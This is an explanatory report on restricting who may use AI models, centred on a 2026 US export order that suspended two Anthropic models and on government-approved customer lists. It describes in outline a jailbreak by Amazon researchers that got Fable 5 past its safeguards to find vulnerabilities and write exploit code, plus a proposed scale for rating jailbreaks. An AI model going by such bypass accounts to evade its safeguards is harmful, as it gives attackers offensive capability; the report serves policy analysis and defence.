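# What regulators would need in order to limit who can use an AI model, a dangerous capability or a training method

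## What it takes to limit a model to certain users

Governments and AI companies sometimes set rules that reserve an AI model for certain people or organisations, or that give some users more of its abilities than others. A user class is a group that one of these rules singles out by an attribute such as nationality, age, profession, employer or licence. Kahn (2026) reported that on 12 June 2026 the US government ordered the AI developer Anthropic to keep all foreign nationals off two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that Anthropic switched both off for everyone. According to Free Press Journal, the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time.

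Customers that evening faced a ban on a product, which is far simpler to run than a limit on users because a company that refuses every request does not need to know who sent it. A limit on uses also treats everyone alike, but it sorts requests by content. Fable 5, for example, diverts or blocks sensitive questions on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, whoever asks them, according to am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida*. Mythos 5 runs on the same underlying model without those restrictions, but its limit is on users, since Anthropic meant it only for vetted government cyber-defenders and research partners. A limit on training binds developers while they build a model, before it has any users. Its enforcers would look for evidence in data centres, perhaps through workload classification, which means inferring what a computing job is doing from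 signals that the machine's operator can observe.

Rule-makers can limit who uses a model instead of limiting what it can do, or the reverse. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, imagines a developer that does not want its language model used for medical diagnosis. The developer could remove medical text from the training data, or vet users and reject anyone who wants to diagnose patients with the model. Vetting keeps the model's medical knowledge available to other users, but the developer has to rely on what applicants say about themselves.

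### Seven requirements

The checklist below is a working one for comparing cases, with no legal standing.

1. Define what is restricted. It may be a whole model, one ability such as writing attack code, a looser set of safeguards, or a copy of the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model; whoever holds them can run it). Engineers have to be able to switch that thing off separately.
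2. Define who qualifies and who certifies it. The rule needs a user class and also a credential: evidence, issued or checked by someone trusted, that a person or organisation has the stated attribute.
3. Verify the person. Somebody has to check that the credential is genuine and that it belongs to the applicant. For business customers this is usually a know-your-customer (KYC) check, which establishes who a customer is, and often who owns it and what it intends.
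4. Refuse or allow at an enforcement point, a place where someone can actually deny access, such as the developer's servers, a cloud provider, an app store or a chip.
5. Tie the approval to actual use. Colleagues share logins, and software agents (programs that carry out tasks on somebody's behalf) send requests under their owner's account.
6. Monitor and keep records, so that the company can notice misuse and reconstruct it afterwards.
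7. Let someone outside the company inspect the arrangement, withdraw access and hear appeals from people whom the company has refused.

A scheme can do well on most of these and still fail on one. Anthropic had an enforcement point in June, since it shut both models off within hours, but it didn't have a nationality for each account. The order was an export control, a legal limit on passing goods, software or technology to foreign countries or persons. US law also recognises a "deemed export": if someone in the United States shares controlled technology with a foreign person there, the law counts this as exporting it to the country that person comes from. Anthropic couldn't have guessed nationality from a user's location, because a nationality test would allow an American in Paris but exclude a French engineer in Boston.

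States certify nationality, but many of the other classes of user that AI companies care about have no official certifier. For example, no single authority can certify who is a "legitimate security researcher", so whoever writes a rule using that term must also choose or create someone to decide who qualifies.

### One request, from login to answer

Suppose a developer lets only vetted defenders use its model to write working exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw). An engineer at an electricity company wants one to test whether a patch holds. The model stays on the developer's servers, and her software sends it requests through an interface called an API.

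Most of the work of limiting access happens before a user logs in. For example, a developer may decide that only staff of infrastructure companies can use its model to write exploits. An employee of one of these companies applies, naming her employer and her purpose. The developer, or an outside body it trusts, checks that the company exists and that she works there, and then marks her account as approved. This is called a verified-access programme, in which approved users get capabilities or looser safeguards that others do not.

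An approved user logs in with a password and a hardware security key. This shows that whoever is logging in has the user's key, but the developer knows the user's employer and job only from the approval file. If the user changes jobs, the file will be wrong until somebody checks again.

Her request then goes through two checks. First, the developer's servers look up whether her account may use this model at all. A refusal here cuts off the whole model and is easy to see. According to am.ee, when Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, running sessions ended in errors, API requests to the model stopped working and new sessions went to a different model. Second, a safety classifier, which is a separate and smaller AI system, reads requests and answers and blocks those that look dangerous. It stops requests for exploits from most accounts, but the developer has loosened it for hers.

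A restriction on a single ability depends heavily on that classifier. An unapproved user who finds a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to do what its safeguards should block, can bypass the identity check and get what the engineer got, even if the vetting is flawless. So a limit on who may use one ability of a widely available model is only as strong as the limit on uses that the developer imposes on everyone else. Withholding the whole model avoids this weakness but also denies outsiders its harmless abilities.

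Once an exploit has passed the classifier and reached an approved user, the developer has no technical way to stop her from forwarding it to anyone. She can share her API key just as easily. The key may be in a script that a dozen colleagues and two contractors run, or in an agent that works overnight, and the developer can't distinguish any of them from her. Issuing one key per person and requiring a new login before each sensitive task would help, but the employer would still have to do some of the checking because only it knows who is using the model. After the June order, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, to evaluate whether they needed internal controls on the nationality of users.

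The developer also needs records of how customers use the model. Login attempts, request volumes and times of use can expose a stolen account without revealing what anyone asked. Telling a patch test from an attack usually requires reading the requests and answers, but some customers buy zero data retention, which means the provider keeps no record of them. The developer can still block these customers' requests as they come in, but it can't review them later.

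Outside inspection is probably the least developed of the seven. Charnock, Tlaie and O'Brien (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that external evaluators often get limited access to a model, limited information and little time. They propose three levels of access. The lowest is black-box access with minimal information, and the highest is white-box access with comprehensive information, which lets the evaluator see inside the model. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. The three levels are meant for testing models for dangerous abilities, and an inspector of a user restriction would need different material, chiefly the approval files, the refusals and the list of accounts that the company has cut off. In the United States, the Commerce Department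 has a centre that tests frontier models, CAISSI (CAISI until autumn 2026), but testing models does not in itself equip it to hear appeals from engineers who have been refused access.

Without inspection, outsiders have to rely on developers' published promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one framework that offers know-your-customer (KYC) screening "for users with high output needs". Screening based on volume would miss a person with one dangerous question. The paper also gives the framework 0% for proof that its containment measures would be sufficient.

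### The same request through a cloud partner, and on the user's own machine

Developers also sell their models through cloud companies, and some publish the weights. The engineer's request then passes through other hands, or through nobody's.

| Step | Developer's own API | Cloud partner | User's own machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login and identity check | Developer | Cloud company | At most once, before download |
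| Safety classifier | Developer | Developer or cloud company, depending on the contract | The user, who can remove it |
| Records of use | Developer | Cloud company; the developer sees what the contract allows | None outside the machine |
| Withdrawal of access | Developer, at once | Cloud company, on request | A time-limited licence key, if there is one |

When a developer offers a model through a cloud partner, all the enforcement points can remain, but the partner controls some of them. Amazon Web Services confirmed in June that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access to both models for users in all regions; The Indian Express' *You might not be able to use Anthropic’s Fable 5. Here’s why* attributes this to Reuters. A government that orders a developer to exclude a class of users therefore relies on a second company to carry out the order, and that company has its own customer records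 and its own standard for verifying customers. Often there is also a third company between the cloud company and the user. If the electricity company had bought a security product built on the model, the cloud company would know the product's vendor but might never learn of the engineer.

A developer loses nearly all control over a model once users run it on their own machines. Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model, and can then remove its safeguards by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of data. Shevlane looked for ways to keep some control over local copies. A developer can send the software only to selected people, or require a licence key that expires. It can encrypt the weights so that the model performs well only with a secret key, which trusted hardware can hold. Another technique makes a model so sensitive to changes in its weights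 that fine-tuning ruins it. Shevlane still called the effort "an uphill struggle" and thought these controls were likely to be less secure than their cloud equivalents. None of them lets the developer monitor what the user does. He wanted more research on local controls anyway, because some products, such as self-driving cars, cannot count on an internet connection.

### Where the idea came from, and what its authors took for granted

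Proposals for graded access have generally said more about what to restrict than about how to identify users. Shevlane, then at the University of Oxford, defined structured access as a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user, who can apply the model as a tool without getting the information needed to rebuild it. He compared it to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. Use controls govern who may do what with the model. Other controls stop people from modifying or reproducing it, since they would otherwise remove the use controls.

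He arrived at this because withholding part of a technology tends to fail. Researchers at Microsoft, worried about offensive output, published a chatbot called DialoGPT without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users either got no text or found substitute code online and had a complete chatbot. He considered OpenAI's handling of its GPT-3 models a better example. Users needed approval, and OpenAI sorted applications into those it considered generally safe, those it disallowed (spam, for instance) and those it judged case by case.

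Shevlane assumed that the model stays in the cloud and that its developer can see the traffic and block accounts. He recognised that many academic labs could not afford the infrastructure and suggested a shared hub with expert staff to decide who gets access to what. He left open how to respect users' privacy while monitoring them. He thought governments could regulate who counts as a suitable user, much as they forbid shops to sell alcohol to minors. But users are harder to check through an API, because the server receives only a key, whereas a shop assistant can see the customer and ask for identification.

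A year later, in *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) named three building blocks the state would need: a process for setting safety standards, visibility into what developers are doing (through reporting duties, audits and protection for whistleblowers), and ways to enforce compliance. Enforcement could go as far as requiring developers to hold a licence to deploy or even develop the most dangerous models. For users, they listed KYC as one of several safeguards for a model with some severe risks and some safe uses. They also wanted developers to have the legal and technical ability to withdraw a model at short notice, and warned against using the model where its sudden withdrawal would itself be dangerous.

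Their plan relied on frontier models staying expensive, so that regulators would have few companies to supervise. They acknowledged this and added that regulators would need far more technical expertise. To stop companies from moving to laxer countries, they suggested rules on which models people in a jurisdiction may use, but such rules work only if somebody can tell where a user is. An approved list of users can also fail once the weights are shared, as their own examples show. Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them in February 2023, and within a week users had posted them on several websites.

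In June 2025 a group of researchers working on AI and cyber defence turned the question round and asked who ought to get more. Under the name differential access they proposed that developers favour defenders over attackers, by promoting an ability widely when its risk is low, managing access to it when the risk is moderate, and denying it by default to all but a few when the risk is high. They sorted the necessary tools into three groups:

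- Identity tools cover the application, the KYC check and the login, with periodic rechecks and, for the riskiest models, access only from secured terminals.
- Capability controls include limits on how much a user may ask, which tools the model may operate and which requests a classifier lets through. A developer might also supply a narrower model that is useful for security work and little else.
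- Monitoring tools log and analyse use.

According to the paper, developers could already set tighter rate limits for users they trusted less. More research was needed on recognising dual-use requests as they arrive and letting only authorised people make them, and on building narrower models that remain good enough to be worth having. Nobody had yet worked out specific know-your-customer (KYC) criteria for the different groups of defenders, which is a large gap for a scheme that might admit tens of thousands of independent researchers. Anthropic's split between Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a year later is much like the paper's plan for such researchers, with filters for most users and a looser version for vetted ones, so at least the filtering had become usable in a commercial product.

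The harder assumption was that defenders would accept monitoring. A company that asks a model to find security flaws in its own network does not want a record of them on someone else's server, and developers who monitor less may win its business. The researchers hoped that privacy-enhancing technologies, such as encryption that allows data to be analyzed without being decrypted, would ease this conflict. They also expected that governments might need to shield developers from liability before many would be willing to give access to risky capabilities.

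Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, published in September, would take the decision away from developers. National AI safety institutes, with an international standards body alongside them, would assign every system to one of three tiers. Systems for learning would be open to anonymous users, weights included. Systems for research and development would carry registration, identity and usage rules that tighten as capability rises. Frontier systems would go only to vetted organisations, with full logging and no public weights. A system's tier is the highest that any of four ratings indicates:

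$$T = \max\{T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S\}$$

In Toh and Jain's formula, the breadth of access $X$, from 0 (nobody) to 1 (anonymous download), must satisfy $X \le B(C, A, D, S)$. Here $C$ is capability, $A$ is autonomy, $D$ is how serious the consequences are in the field of use, and $S$ combines the declared purpose with demonstrated safety. The ceiling $B$ never rises as capability, autonomy or consequence increases, and never falls as demonstrated safety improves. A tutoring program that can act for long periods on delegated authority therefore belongs well above the learning tier, whatever its makers call it. Toh and Jain give $B$ no numerical scale, so the formula shows only the direction of policy, and the regulator has to set every threshold.

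The paper presents its scheme as a way to decide who may have a capability, but all four ratings describe systems. It specifies little about people beyond "registration, identity" and vetting. It leaves institutions that mostly don't exist yet to decide which document proves that someone belongs in a tier, who checks it, and how the approval stays with that person once an agent is using the account. The paper concedes that the plan depends on such institutions, on a young science of evaluation and on coordination across borders, and that weights leak and some developers will publish regardless. It claims only that tiers would make the uncontrolled spread of frontier models rarer and more expensive.

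## The 2026 US order to keep foreign nationals off two Anthropic models

When the US government first restricted access to an AI model by nationality, Anthropic shut out Americans too, even though governments officially certify nationality. The dispute ended with a stricter filter on what Fable 5 would answer, and Anthropic never had to sort its users by citizenship.

### From launch to shutdown and back

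In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to only about 50 partners, according to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. On Tuesday 9 June it released two successors, Fable 5 to the general public and Mythos 5 to a small number of partners. The government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved its release, according to a person close to the company cited by Reuters in iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

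At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He told the company to apply for a licence before sending either model to any destination in the world or giving it to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, Bloomberg's account of the letter in The Straits Times, reports that he also threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that night and left its other models running.

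Talks started almost at once. US officials told Anthropic that they would lift the restrictions once it had dealt with their security concerns, according to people familiar with the talks cited in a Bloomberg report carried by Fortune (2026). *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) notes that on 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of trusted organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June after a review. Fable 5 came back on 1 July. Press counts differ by a day because the controls lasted 18 days and Fable 5 was unavailable for 19.

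### The disputed bypass

The order came after the government learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, which is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards so that it identified several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic and the government broadly agree on these facts but disagree about how dangerous the bypass was.

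Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports the company's own tests, which found that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. If these results are right, the bypass gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get from other products. However, the tests cover only the flaws in the Amazon report, and the claim that the technique exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos 5 apart is Anthropic's own judgement. More than 80 security executives and experts backed the company in an open letter within two days, and PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos* later put the number above 120. Their support carries some weight as professional opinion but does not independently confirm the test results.

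David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who sided with the government, said that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had demonstrated a serious jailbreak, and that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model. In his account, as summarised in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), Anthropic refused and Commerce turned to export controls as a last resort. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness". Anthropic objected that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. It said that no safeguard in the industry could stop every jailbreak, and that recalling models over such findings would halt nearly all new releases.

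Both sides cite the government's testing centre, then called CAISI. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". But when members of Congress asked in July who had assessed the danger, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Commerce bureau that runs export controls, pointed to CAISI. Both statements can be true, because a model may have the best safeguards on the market and still be dangerous when they fail. But if CAISI did think well of the original safeguards, its opinion is poor support for an emergency order. This account of CAISI's opinion comes from Anthropic, which has an obvious interest in it.

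To settle the matter, Anthropic trained a new safety classifier on the behaviour described in the report. It says the classifier blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. That figure is the company's own and covers only one technique, so it is weak evidence of how well Fable 5 would resist a different one. Anthropic admitted that the classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding, and that these requests went to the weaker Opus 4.8. Some users complained within days that the model had become worse, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

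Lutnick had restricted who could use the models, and Anthropic got that restriction lifted by tightening a limit on what users could do, which applies to Americans and foreigners alike. This suggests that officials were worried mainly about what the model would do for anybody, and that they restricted access by nationality because export law gave them the power to do so.

### A proposed scale for jailbreaks

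Part of the trouble was that the two sides had no common measure of how bad a bypass is. Anthropic distinguishes between minor jailbreaks, which get a model to do something its safeguards block only as a precaution, narrow harmful ones, which unlock a specific dangerous behaviour, and universal ones, which unlock a whole class of them. It placed the Amazon technique in the first group. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners it has begun drafting a finer scale, which would score each jailbreak on four criteria:

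- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, weaker AI models included.
- Breadth is the number of distinct offensive tasks for which the same technique works.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little skill and effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack.
- Discoverability is how easily someone else could obtain the technique.

A jailbreak can score high on the last two and still be harmless. For example, someone may post a trick online that works on the first attempt but produces only information that any search engine would return. If Anthropic's comparison with other models is correct, the Amazon technique would score low on capability gain, however easy it was to use.

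Anthropic's outline has no rule for combining the four scores and no level at which a government should step in. For the most severe class, such as a jailbreak that attackers are already using to cripple power grids, the company promises to start countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity. A regulator could use the scale to explain an order or to set the conditions for lifting it. But someone other than the developer would have to do the scoring, since the disagreement in June was largely about capability gain, which Anthropic had measured itself.

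### Whether using a model is an export

Commerce acted under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally works from a public list of more than 3,000 items, which exporters can check to see whether they need a licence. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a legal memorandum that predates the case, describes this list. BIS can also write privately to a single company to say that certain transactions now require a licence. Such an "is informed" letter takes effect at once, without public notice or comment. BIS has sent such letters to the chipmaker Nvidia about sales to China, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* therefore says the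 instrument is not new, but calls the breadth of this order unprecedented.

Bloomberg, not the government, published the letter on 16 June. Lutnick cited two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a rule that lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The law firm says the models' reported hacking abilities give concern about that risk some factual basis, but it knows of no precedent for using a rule about particular countries to require a licence for all foreign nationals.

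The order applied to people inside the United States through the deemed-export rule, which covers only releases of controlled technology or source code. The rule treats a release to a foreign person as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. US citizens and lawful permanent residents are not foreign persons under these rules. A French engineer in Boston with a green card could therefore have kept her access under Lutnick's wording, although Anthropic used the phrase "any foreign national" in its own summary.

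It is unclear whether a user who sends a question to a model and reads the reply receives any technology. Rozenshtein, a law professor, separates three things that Commerce might have meant to control. The first is the model weights. He thinks export law fits these best, because whoever has the weights has the technology. But the weights never leave Anthropic's servers, so a control on them would affect only foreign employees who work with them directly. Some of those employees may be the researchers needed to repair the safeguards.

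Commerce might instead have meant to control the models' answers. The regulations define technology as information necessary for developing, producing or using a controlled item, and working instructions for a cyberweapon could qualify. This theory avoids the question of release, since a user plainly receives the answer. But it fits Lutnick's letter badly. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick named the two models but no category of output, and did not identify the controlled items that the answers would help anyone build.

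The third possibility is that any use of the running model counts, and most of the legal criticism concerns this reading. BIS issued advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 to the effect that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands, and in 2016 it explained that merely potential access to technology is not a release. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access and was still pending at the end of June. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that lawmakers thought BIS lacked that power. (Legislators do sometimes pass bills to confirm powers that an agency already has, so this is suggestive and no more.)

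Commerce's best argument may be that access lets a user gradually extract some of the technology through distillation, which means asking a model a huge number of questions and training another model on the replies. Anthropic itself has warned that foreign laboratories do this. Harvard Law Review counters that engineers can laboriously reconstruct source code from the machine-readable version of ordinary software, yet the regulations exclude that version from deemed exports. The critics seem to have the stronger argument on this point, at least until Congress changes the law.

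### Criticism and the government's answers

Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June, in a letter that the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether other models had the same ability, whether Commerce had tested those models against the same standard, and whether it had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first. They also asked who could restore access and by what criteria. Five days later Legion LegalTech, a US company that builds software for lawyers and a customer of Anthropic, sued the US government. The company said it had lost overnight the tool at the centre of its development work, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). It asked the judge to vacate the order, arguing in part that Commerce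 had exceeded its powers. Commerce withdrew the order a week after the filing.

Kessler gave some of the government's answers at a House hearing in July (S&P Global, 2026). He would not confirm that Amazon's chief executive had raised the alarm with the White House, but insisted that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". He said the government had made its own assessment, and that an "is informed" letter did not need the sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that licence applications require. His answer did not cover the other half of the legal basis, the power over emerging technologies, which Lutnick had also invoked. The four House members had asked specifically about the interagency consultation and public notice that, on their reading, the 2018 act requires before anyone uses that power.

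Other critics objected to the choice of target. Anthropic was already in court with the Pentagon, which had blacklisted the company after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* described the order as selective action against a disfavoured firm, without published criteria. The Cato Institute argued in October that a company cannot get a court to examine such an order if the government need not publish its reasons. That seems too strong, since Legion sued over this order within eleven days, but secrecy certainly makes such a case harder to argue.

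The order can also be defended without trusting anyone's motives. Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, presents the case for a quick and sweeping suspension on the grounds that officials who believe a jailbreak gives foreigners a dangerous ability should stop the transfer first and argue about the technical merits later. This argument is persuasive for a few days, but it weakens with every week that officials publish neither their evidence nor the conditions for lifting the order. It also does not explain why they left alone other models that could apparently do the same.

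### What sorting users by nationality would have required

To keep Fable 5 running for everyone the order didn't cover, Anthropic would have had to work out which users were foreign nationals. An online service usually knows a user's IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection), billing country and perhaps phone number, but these are evidence only of where someone lives or pays.

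| Evidence | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| IP address | Roughly where the connection comes from, unless the user hides it | The citizenship of the person typing |
| Billing country | Where the payer has a card or account | Whether the payer is a citizen, or even the user |
| Phone number | Which country's network issued the number | Who holds it now, and that person's citizenship |
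| US passport | US citizenship | Whether the passport holder is the one using the account |
| Foreign passport | One foreign citizenship | Whether the holder is also a US citizen or permanent resident |
| US permanent resident card | Residence status that takes the holder outside the order | Whether the status still holds, and who is using the account |

A US passport would have been enough to prove that someone was not a foreign person under Lutnick's wording, even if they had a second nationality, because a US citizen is not a foreign person. A foreign passport would not have proved that its holder was a foreign person, so Anthropic would have had to ask for another document before turning them away. Many Americans have no passport and could offer a birth certificate instead, but it has no photograph to compare with a face.

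Dual nationality would matter more if a future order named particular countries. The deemed-export rule goes by a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, so someone who was born in Russia and later became Canadian counts as Canadian. Checking only her Russian passport would give the wrong result, and so would checking only her Canadian one if she had since acquired another citizenship or permanent residency. A company would need her documents and the date she acquired each status.

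Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". At a million document checks a day, checking 200 million people would take 200 days. The company could still have avoided an all-or-nothing choice after the first night by keeping the model off and restoring access to people as they proved their status. Selective compliance would probably have locked most customers out for weeks while a growing minority regained access.

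Business customers would have been harder to screen than individuals. Legion is an American company, but its developers include Canadians who work from Canada. Their requests would reach Anthropic through the company's account, so checking where the company is registered would not identify them. Anthropic would have had to make every business customer issue a separate login to each person, declare which of them were US citizens or permanent residents, and update the list whenever somebody joined, left or changed status. Greenberg Traurig told customers to look beyond logins to internal tools and autonomous agents that call the model, and to systems that switch to the newest model automatically. Through such systems, a firm could send a foreign contractor's work to Fable 5 without anyone having decided to.

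Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sold access to Fable 5 through their clouds, sometimes to software vendors with customers of their own. For a nationality rule to work through these intermediaries, each request would need to include a statement that the user is eligible, with the name of whoever checked and the date the check expires. The vendor would have to get the statement from the user's employer, and the cloud company would have to pass it on unaltered. Anthropic would refuse any request without one. It would not need to see passports, but it would rely on checks by companies it may never have dealt with.

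The checks Anthropic needs depend on the unsettled legal question. If only the weights are controlled technology, Anthropic has to screen the employees who handle them, whom it can already identify. If every use of the model is an export, it has to screen every user. If the model's answers are controlled, screening users isn't enough, because an American engineer could paste a reply into a chat channel that a foreign colleague reads. After receiving Lutnick's letter, Anthropic had to guess which of these it was required to prevent, on a Friday evening and under threat of criminal penalties, and only switching everything off was safe under all three readings.

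### How exporters check staff and customers

Companies that export arms or sensitive technology have faced nationality rules for decades, but their task is smaller than Anthropic's. A US employer learns a recruit's citizenship or immigration status from the hiring paperwork. When it sponsors a foreign engineer for one of several kinds of work visa, it must also state whether it needs an export licence for the technology the engineer will see. Until the licence arrives, the employer can keep the controlled drawings on a separate drive or behind a locked door. Anthropic could have applied the same procedure to its own staff, though the project would have lost some researchers.

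Exporters screen customers mainly by comparing their names with government lists, such as the Entity List of organisations whose purchases need a licence, and by asking where the goods are going and what they are for. For ordinary commercial technology, they seldom ask a buyer for each employee's citizenship. Arms exporters have to go further, because US rules can also restrict which nationalities within a foreign customer's workforce may see military technical data. They manage this with contracts that name the parties and with a limited set of documents. Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel, whom the Cato Institute quotes, observe that export rules suit separate transfers of fixed information between known parties, whereas an AI model keeps producing new answers for users who may be anonymous.

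Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, said on ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that the Biden administration generally exempted its controls on emerging technology from the deemed-export rule because it worried about the effect on business in the United States. So in June Anthropic had no well-practised system of nationality checks to borrow, only methods for small, known groups.

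### Whether it could happen again

Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 worldwide. Its account of the changes describes the new classifier, more government testing before release and faster sharing of information about jailbreaks, but does not mention a nationality check. The company later added verification tiers for cybersecurity work, but vetting people for one sensitive use is a much smaller job than establishing every customer's citizenship. It is unclear whether any AI service has built a check that could establish citizenship on that scale at short notice.

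Officials have kept open the option of using export controls again. Kessler told the House committee in July that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the voluntary review process that President Trump had ordered on 2 June. In October Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and a vice chair of the White House's AI task force, called export controls an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) reports that he cited earlier limits on exporting encryption and on foreign nationals' use of a technology. By Michael's account, Anthropic was under controls within two hours of refusing to withdraw its model. No company could collect and check its customers' documents in that time, so to keep serving Americans under a similar order, a company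 would need to know its customers' nationalities before the order arrived.

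## Government-approved customer lists in the United States

Two weeks after the nationality order, US officials turned to lists of named customers, which didn't require anyone to prove citizenship. On 26 June 2026 OpenAI opened its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, only to about 20 customers whose names it had given to the government. Hours later Anthropic announced that it could restore access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. A developer can easily enforce such a list because it already knows its business customers and can switch the model on for their accounts alone. But a list of names doesn't include the reasons for choosing them, so its fairness depends on who writes it and how, and the administration has published almost nothing about either.

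### What the order of 2 June provides

The lists came while agencies were still carrying out Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June. Most of the order is about protecting computer systems from AI-assisted hacking. It directs agencies to strengthen federal networks within 30 days and the Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers. Only its third section deals with the release of new models.

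That section gave officials 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how good a model is at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, uses the results to decide which models are "covered frontier models". The test measures only hacking ability, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen would not be covered on that ground. Officials also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers can ask whether a model they are building is covered and give the government access to it for up to 30 days. Developers can also work with the government to select "trusted partners" who get the model early, to promote innovation and the security of critical infrastructure.

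The order counts the 30 days back from the day the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", though press reports often describe them as a review before public release. The government therefore gets the model first, then the partners, then everyone else. Because the order doesn't limit how long the partner stage may last, officials could finish their review in 30 days and then ask a company to keep the model with its partners for months, while still complying with the order.

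The section's last clause states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or clearance of new models. In July, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described the order as barring such licensing, but the clause limits only what officials can do under that section, and another clause preserves agencies' powers under other laws. Those powers include export control, which Commerce used against Anthropic ten days after Trump signed the order. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a company that officials left off a list would have to sue under another law.

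A separate part of the order directs the Treasury to form a vulnerability clearinghouse with the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA. Several companies with powerful models may scan the same software at once and find the same flaws, and someone has to decide which flaws are real and which to fix first. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate the scanning, confirm the findings and distribute patches. Participation is voluntary, and the order gives the clearinghouse no authority over who may use a model.

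### Two lists in one day

Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Axios' source said officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Lutnick on 24 June, and Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it.

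OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) refers to a small group of trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". According to The Information, Altman told staff in a memo that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". The main difference between the two descriptions is whether officials could refuse a customer. OpenAI executives gave reporters an account in between, published in WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*, in which the company sends the government a list and gets feedback on it. The executives said they couldn't explain how the White House was approving customers.

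The public got the model on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Before then, Commerce's testing centre, then called CAISI, ran further tests while OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. According to Axios, a source told reporters on 7 July that the administration had cleared OpenAI to go ahead. Altman told CNBC on 9 July that he had had a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Fortune (2026).

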